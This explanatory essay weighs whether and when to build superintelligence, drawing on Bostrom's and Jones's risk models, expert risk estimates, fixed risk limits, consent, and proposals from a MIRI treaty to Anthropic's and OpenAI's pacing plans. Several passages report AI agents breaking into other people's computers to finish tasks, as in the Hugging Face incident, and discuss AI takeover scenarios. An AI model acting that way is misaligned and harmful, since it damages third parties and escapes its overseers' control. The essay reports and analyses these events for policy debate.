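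Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. He later found that his code had missed the best answer in some cases because of a mistake. The corrected results favor a pause for some values where the original results did not.

### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more willing to take the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He responds to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by arguing that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing.

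His basic calculation considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it therefore increases their life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. This is the break-even formula with B at 1,400, W at 40 and L at zero, because a dead person has no more years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, p would have to be below 33%.

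Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The table shows some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a 3% annual discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20%, no discount | Starting risk 20%, 3% discount | Starting risk 50%, no discount | Starting risk 50%, 3% discount |
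|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are proportions of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18% in a year, a gain of two percentage points. In the model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, which cancels almost all of the gain. After eight months, the risk of dying cancels all of the gain, and waiting longer would do more harm than good.

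The answer depends heavily on that 1 in 40. A constant yearly chance of death of 2.5% gives an average of 40 remaining years, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the model used that rate throughout, the wait in the eight-month case would be about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be years instead of months.

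Risk aversion makes less difference here than in Jones's models, because Bostrom assumes only a little of it. He applies it to years of life instead of consumption and sets it at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. In the simple comparison of 1,400 years with 40, this would lower the limit from 97% to about 93%. At 0.8, which describes someone who cares much less about the thousandth year than the tenth, the limit would be 51%.

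Bostrom favours moving quickly until general AI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first general AI exists, when researchers can examine the real system. In one scenario, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year. A risk that started at 20% would be about 10.5% by the end, which is the best time to launch in his model. If tests during the pause show that the system is more dangerous than expected, the pause should last longer. However, the burst of progress is an assumption, and the plan also requires somebody to be able to hold the system back at that point.

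Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, drive work underground or turn into a permanent ban. Computers could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would make delay less harmful, because more people would survive the wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years.

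*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in the present circumstances abhorrent. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that people want more than years of life. They may also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which a person can have without having any relatives.

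### Whether future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, but says that anyone asking what timing is best overall would have to consider them. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few decades would prevent very few. Suppose humanity's future after the present generation is worth 10,000, on the scale where success is worth 100, failure −300 and not building 50. People would have that future if they built advanced AI successfully or if they didn't build it. The highest acceptable risk of failure then falls from 12.5% to 50/10,400, or about 0.5%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth 104, which is more than the entire benefit to people now alive.

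This assumes that humanity is safe without advanced AI. If there were a 5% chance that something else would destroy it, and advanced AI would remove that danger, the limit would rise to about 5.5%. When future generations count for this much, the best choice is roughly whichever path is less likely to end in extinction. McAleese (2022) similarly concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else that could destroy humanity, and to increase it if AI is comparatively safe.

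If Jones gives the future more weight and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, even if AI makes consumption unlimited. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer and his model assumes that without AI none of them would. The second result depends heavily on that assumption. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate within 200 years, nearly all of those later generations would live longer anyway, and very little of the benefit would be due to AI.

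Some philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything. Anyone who agrees with them can ignore these larger numbers, but still has to weigh the deaths of everyone alive, including about two billion children.

### Estimates of the risk

Applying any of these limits requires some idea of p. In September 2026, Christiano put the chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI within three years at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). His November estimates, mentioned earlier, were nearer to 10% than 1% for a takeover within a year, and about even odds if developers went as fast as they could. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to work from, so any such number is a subjective opinion.

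In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026)). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen (凤凰网 2026). Huang is right that the number is not a research result, but neither is any much lower number he might prefer.

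Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. That simplifies the result, which depended on how the question was worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI in general and 10% when it was about people being unable to control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The two wordings went to different groups of researchers, but the gap still suggests that many were not reporting a carefully worked-out belief. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part.

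Professional forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but came little closer to agreement. The superforecasters also gave only about a 2% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. They therefore underestimated the speed of progress, but this doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

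These figures are estimates, not measurements, because measuring the risk would require counting how many of many worlds that built advanced AI met with disaster. The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods. People could survive a takeover, and a risk over one year is not comparable with a risk over 80 years. The risk also depends on what developers do, so a forecaster who expects them to be careful can give a low number without thinking that careless development would be safe.

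With γ at 2 and no increase in lifespans, the limit in Jones's table is 4.9%. A risk of 0.38% is well below that, and Hinton's 10–20% is far above it. If AI would double lifespans, the limit rises enough to include Hinton's estimate. So two people could both accept his estimate of p and still disagree about whether to build, because one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects only more wealth.

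Estimates of how much a delay would lower the risk can be more useful than estimates of the risk itself. Christiano thinks AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms, since thieves could easily steal the results, though he admits that few people share his view on stopping now. He thinks fixing this weakness would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). On Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk is about 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. With the real death rate, 0.7 points would be enough. So someone could support a delay of this length without being sure whether the overall risk was 5% or 20%.

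### Fixed limits on risk

In some dangerous industries, regulators set a limit on risk in advance instead of weighing each project's risks against its benefits. Aircraft makers have to meet their one-in-a-billion limit regardless of how much a plane would benefit passengers. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. A fixed limit stops a company from justifying any level of danger by promising enormous benefits. This is a particular worry with AI, where the promised benefits include the end of disease.

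In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider how to do the same for AI. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. Most AI companies have used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better justified, because people care about risk itself, but capabilities are easier to test. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

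Even the risks in the optimistic forecasts would exceed the limits people have suggested. A 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Buhl and colleagues gave an example limit of a 1 in 10 million chance a year that a single model causes at least 1,000 deaths. British regulators treat an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, the limit for killing everyone would be about 1 in 800 billion a year.

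The main objection to a fixed limit is that it leaves out the benefits people give up. Society can be strict about aircraft because little is lost when a design is rejected, since the airline can keep flying the old one. If advanced AI would save tens of millions of lives a year, a limit copied from aviation could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Whoever sets the limit can allow for this by making it less strict, but that means weighing the benefits once, in advance. Doing so in advance still has some advantage, because an official who sets a limit before a particular system exists is under less pressure than a company with a finished product and a rival close behind.

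### Precaution and the worst case

Under a precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious danger even if nobody has proved that it is real. The US senator Bernie Sanders applied this reasoning to AI. According to Common Dreams, he cited Hinton's 10–20% chance of disaster and asked whether people should do everything in their power to prevent it. He wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

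The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are usually risks on every side and a rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. Supporters of superintelligence say it could help to cure diseases, limit climate change and end scarcity. If they might be right, not building it also carries a serious danger that nobody has disproved, so the principle forbids that too.

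A defender of precaution can answer that if holding off turns out to be a mistake, people can still build advanced AI later, whereas they can't reverse a decision to build it if it destroys them. Hinton makes the same point when he says that there would be no second chance. This is a good reason to wait while there is something to learn by waiting. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, which also rules out changing course, and waiting does not help people who will die in the meantime.

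Under maximin, a more exact rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the numerical example, the worst outcome of building is −300 and not building is worth 50, so maximin forbids building, even if the chance of failure is one in a trillion. In daily life, the same rule would forbid people from ever crossing a road, because they could be killed.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, terrible for most regulation but allows exceptions. It can make sense when regulators cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it would not require giving up too much. The first two conditions fit advanced AI fairly well. The third is disputed, and Sunstein warns that caution could forfeit enormous gains from technologies that might work miracles. Maximin also gives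 no clear answer if the worst case without AI is extinction too, perhaps from a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so people have to ask which is more likely to lead to it.

### The burden of proof

People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is can sometimes agree on who should have the burden of proof. One proposal is that nobody may build advanced AI until they have shown that it is safe enough. Similarly, drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the regulator does not have to prove that it is harmful to keep it off the market.

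The builder knows most about the system, can pay for the tests and will profit from success, but may also have reasons to accept a risk that other people would refuse. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors should accept a higher risk, even though they value their own survival. The post draws the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Somebody who is willing to build at a risk of 10% but not at 20% may go ahead once a technique halves a 20% risk.

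But whether a burden of proof is reasonable depends on the standard of proof. Requiring builders to show in advance that the risk is below 1 in 10 million a year would amount to a permanent ban, because no available method can show that. If they need only show that they have found no serious problem, almost any developer could pass. The rule therefore needs a limit that somebody could meet, and choosing that limit raises all the earlier questions about benefits and losses.

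Critics of drug regulation, however, have long said that patients die while a useful medicine waits for approval, and that officials get more blame for allowing a bad drug than for delaying a good one. A dying patient could similarly ask opponents of AI to prove that a delay was worth it. The best answer is that a bad drug harms the people who take it and can be withdrawn by doctors, while a failed superintelligence could harm everyone and may leave nobody alive to withdraw it.

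### Risk without consent

Bostrom's patient can refuse the operation, but nobody has offered most of the world's people a similar choice about AI. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the large AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, according to 凤凰网. On this view, a developer that imposes a grave risk on people who haven't agreed to it wrongs them even if the gamble is a good one, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the patient would probably benefit.

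Expected value can't account for this objection because it adds together everyone's gains and losses, which differ from person to person. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young, comfortable people do better to wait. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would benefit them more. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country might reasonably refuse a bet that an 80-year-old with cancer would accept, and no single launch date would suit them both.

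If everyone had a veto over every risk, however, hardly anyone could do anything. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and power stations endanger people who live downwind. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) discusses this as the problem of paralysis. One common reply is that a risk is acceptable without individual consent if it belongs to a practice that leaves each person better off on the whole, as traffic arguably does. Advanced AI might leave the 80-year-old better off on the whole but not the 20-year-old.

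Another reply is that governments could consent on people's behalf, as they do when they license a power station. That would be better than leaving the choice to a few companies. But voters in one country cannot consent for people in other countries, who would face the same risk, and people not yet born cannot vote.

Stopping AI also affects people who have not agreed to it. At the present rate, about 300 million people would die during a five-year pause, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. Many people think it is worse to expose somebody to a new danger than to fail to provide a cure that does not yet exist. On this view, a company that builds AI needs people's consent in a way that a government imposing a pause does not. The difference is less clear when the government prevents others from developing the cure, because it is then doing more than failing to help.

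## The main positions on whether to build

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that safety schemes have many components and that people can get any of them wrong. They disagree about how likely a scheme is to fail, how bad a failure would be, and whether refraining from building advanced AI would make the world any safer.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangers to humanity, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably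 safe and controllable, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

A person can sign the Statement without thinking that safety schemes will probably fail. They need only think that nobody has shown the schemes would work, the weaker claim in step 3, and that the possible harm is grave enough to justify waiting. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "broad" consensus. Hinton and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, shared computing's highest prize for the same line of research, yet they disagree about whether an AI takeover is a serious danger. If a few dissenters could block a consensus, the prohibition might continue long after most researchers were satisfied. Supporters can answer that scientists have reached broad agreement on other contested questions, such as whether vaccines are safe, without convincing everybody.

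MIRI makes the stronger claim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls loss of control the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon, and says it would probably lead to extinction. The main worry is a design flaw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can adjust a trained model by hand to give it a chosen goal. It adds that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI would therefore accept step 5 even if it were much less pessimistic about step 3.

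Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to put a prohibition into effect. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other countries. It would last, potentially for decades, until people could develop superintelligence safely. The treaty is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Governments would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using today's AI.

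In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and would pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations. The ban on superintelligence would remain even if researchers learned to build it safely, so the bill goes further than the Statement or MIRI. A ban on AI above a certain level of ability is hard to apply, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by limiting the amount of computing used in training.

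### A ban can fail too

A ban is also a scheme with many parts, and people can set up or run each of them badly. A country might hide a data centre, inspectors might miss it, or a government might sign the treaty and later break it. If a ban had to last 30 years, and each year there was a 2% chance that a secret project would build superintelligence, the ban would have about a 45% chance of failing. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.2% would cut the total to about 6%.

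Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the agreement because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and give inspectors access to the data centres that use them. The agreement would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million, could reach it in a week. Many governments could afford that many, so the agreement depends on finding hidden data centres quickly.

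Investigators would look for hidden sites through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. One method may find a site that another misses. If five methods each independently missed half of all hidden sites, about 3% of the sites would escape all five. However, a government hiding its own project could weaken several methods at once by falsifying records, turning inspectors away and frightening potential whistleblowers. The draft partly allows for this by supporting the United States and China in checking on each other by their own means.

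The limit on training would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would be as powerful as a run of about 10²⁷ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better methods, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to reveal violations. The research limit seems the weakest part of the plan, because a few people can work on an algorithm in a private house without using much electricity, and the ban needs both this limit and the chip limit to hold. It helps that researchers usually need many chips to find out whether an idea works on a large scale.

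Countries that stayed outside the coalition would be another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would pressure such countries with export controls and sanctions, and disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Bombing a data centre to do this could start a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high if the United States raced for dominance, but these ratings are their own judgements.

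A failed ban is less final than a failed safety scheme around a superintelligence. A hidden data centre does no irreversible harm while engineers are still building it, so inspectors may have months to find and close it. Even a secret project that succeeds need not end in disaster. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a ban and 60% from a secret project, which would have poorer safeguards. The ban then lowers the total risk if it fails less than a third of the time. Nobody has a good estimate of any of these numbers, though, and the comparison leaves out the downsides of a ban.

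Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ceding the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and hurting industry. It would also create some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, although they think the present course creates more. They concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today and that further progress in AI could make it less effective. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to begin by building what they call an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring technology needed to halt AI development if governments decide to. Someone who opposes a ban now could still support this, because it leaves open whether to halt development.

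### When a state would choose to stop

Opponents of a moratorium often say that no government would keep to one, because each would do better by racing, no matter what its rival did. Roussel and colleagues test this claim with a game theory model in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. Pausing carries no such risk but is slower, and a state with a large enough lead can pause and still win. The best result for a state is to build superintelligence first and safely, which has a payoff of 1.

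Whether two states race to build superintelligence or pause depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how sure they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear losing more, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Sometimes the leader pauses while the other state races to overtake it. In other cases, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it does not.

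A simplified version shows why trust matters. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing, a state that races against a pausing rival always wins, and the risk is 15% whether one state races or both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe. A state that breaks the pause then gets:

0.85 − 0.15C

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. So if a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, neither state gains by breaking the pause. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, however large C is, because the 15% risk is the same whether or not it joins, and racing gives it some chance of winning.

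If some of the benefits spread to the loser, so that it got 0.3 instead of nothing, C would only need to be above about 1.3. In the full model, too, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner has less of an advantage. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because a state has less reason to take a risk for something that may be impossible.

The 15% figure matters as much as C does. In the simplified version, a government that put the risk at 1% would keep to a pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 49 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of experts, in which the median forecast for extinction is often around 5%, with higher forecasts for a wider range of disasters. They argue that people increasingly see loss of control as very harmful, and they cite open letters and opinion polls, including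 a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause extinction. Such polls are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. Still, the model is a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. It also gives a reason to take verification seriously, because if each state will pause only if the other does, inspections like those in MIRI's draft could determine whether they pause or race.

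### Building at a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to keep building but to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons, both from the summer of that year. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident made him worry that, within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet using a network of hijacked computers. When people proposed slowing down in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were so weak that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

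In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on people's choices, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. So he accepts step 4 but believes that careful companies and good laws can stop step 3 from being true. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

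Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the law Anthropic's CEO wants. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. Models would have to meet safety standards suited to their abilities. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.

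Anthropic has already moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and will delay it further if the safeguards are not ready by then. It is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period.

A waiting period limits how often companies can move to a new generation of AI, but not how large an advance each generation is. Even if AI could train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four new generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait 26. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety organisation CivAI, objects that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than today (Common Dreams).

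A more basic objection is that the companies judge their own safety. Anthropic would decide whether building AI safely had become impossible, and stopping would cost it an enormous amount of money. Amodei's promise to stop also doesn't specify what finding would trigger it, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how it would find out if it couldn't.

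Amodei replies that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and his proposed law would let the authorities overrule the companies. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of the proposal but doubts that Anthropic will back it. He says the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and mostly prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe.

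Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think the plan would fail even with an honest company and an independent regulator. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one at a time would let companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The risk of a mistake also grows with each model reviewed. If regulators examine 20 models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and their tests miss a fifth of the dangerous ones, the chance that they approve at least one dangerous model is about 18%.

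This objection is serious, but it partly applies to a ban too, because somebody must eventually judge that the ban is safe to lift. The advantage of a ban is that it stays in place if nobody can tell whether lifting it is safe. A licensing law could have the same effect if it forbade training until the developer had shown that the model would be safe. Under Amodei's plan, as Mynavi News describes it, the authorities could instead step in when a model fell short of the standard, so they would have to do more of the work of finding the problem.

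Other critics say such laws would go too far. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of AI are too varied for a single licensing body to handle, and that such a body would hold too much power and face political pressure from every side. He also doubts that leaving companies alone will work, and would have private organisations do much of the checking. The Blaze's opinion article *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors. These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but they don't make a safety scheme less likely to fail.

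### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. As a reason for caution, they write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. People could then lose control even if every component of the safety scheme worked as planned.

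Altman and Brockman therefore want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and would add to the safeguards that OpenAI wants companies to show at each level of capability. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. They accept step 5 in that case, but otherwise consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

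Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports the main objection, which is that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. The plan relies on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code (Infocom). Business Standard points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has clearly defined when an AI becomes too capable to deploy.

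OpenAI can reply that it published its figures as a first step towards a common measure. It also says that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But if caution puts companies at such a disadvantage, they have a strong reason to break a voluntary agreement, so OpenAI's complaint is also an argument for enforcement.

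Christiano is more worried than either company. He recommends slowing down, transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He considers the existing fixes promising but partial, and says that on their current path, developers may have to stop altogether. A supporter of prohibition could ask why he doesn't call for a ban now, given how dangerous he thinks it would be for developers to rush ahead. This is partly because he hopes precautions will make the risk much lower. But he thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, so his view of the danger is much closer to MIRI's than to Amodei's.

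### Those who think catastrophe unlikely

LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI (TVW). Some measures against a takeover would increase that danger by leaving a few approved companies in control of AI.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI need not want to take over. Animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, they said, but AI did not evolve in this way. On this view, a badly built AI may do damage, as a badly built bridge may, but it will not fight to stay in control. This is mainly an objection to step 4.

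The usual reply is that an AI could seek control as a means to some other aim. The Hugging Face agents, for example, broke into other people's computers to complete their tasks, with no sign of wanting to dominate anyone. This shows that a system can behave dangerously without an instinct to survive, though it doesn't prove that a more capable system would disempower humanity.

### Relying on society's resilience

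The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend another version of continued building in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. An invention does little until businesses work out how to use it, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Society would therefore have time to find and correct errors in AI.

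Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much of the protection to come from outside the model. A model asked to write a polite email cannot always distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can still block the fraud. They accept that models will sometimes misbehave and want to limit the damage through monitoring, restricted access and other ordinary security measures. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would create single points of failure. They accept steps 1 and 2 of the argument but expect layers of protection throughout society to keep the failures in step 3 from causing the catastrophe in step 4.

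Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of environmental warnings. Its two authors, who claim no special knowledge of AI, say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the plausible remedies are less novel and sweeping. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition. However, they agree that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and the five-step argument does not require an AI to have a will of its own.

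Events in 2026 give this position some support. Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion, and a public registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package. But some of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked noticed nothing. The main difficulty is that slow adoption protects people only from AI that someone other than its developer has to adopt. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were taking part in a test at the company that built them, and developers can also use new models straight away to speed up their own research. Resilience also depends on surviving the first serious failure, and Yudkowsky's first-critical-try argument is that people might not.

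The opinion article in The Blaze adds that earlier warnings did not come true. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of fake news and spam, and no disaster followed when people got better models. The article is right to demand specific evidence from people who predict catastrophe. But a false alarm about a weak model that wrote fake news is weak evidence about whether agents that break into companies are safe.

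### The argument from rivals

A person can accept the first four steps and still want to build advanced AI because they think somebody else will build it anyway. After the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. President Trump has also stressed the importance of beating China.

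The same reasoning keeps people working at the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) quotes Benton as saying that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

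Building first reduces the risk only if it stops a more dangerous rival from building or makes the rival's system safer. Suppose a careful company's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 25% chance. If both build, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40%, compared with 25% if only the rival builds. Competition might also make both of them cut corners on safety.

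Amodei thinks his company, Anthropic, can improve its rivals' behaviour. In what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic adopts a safety practice, attracts recruits because of it, and so pushes other companies to copy it. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. So the policy reduces the total risk only if the benefit of spreading these practices outweighs the harm from the extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

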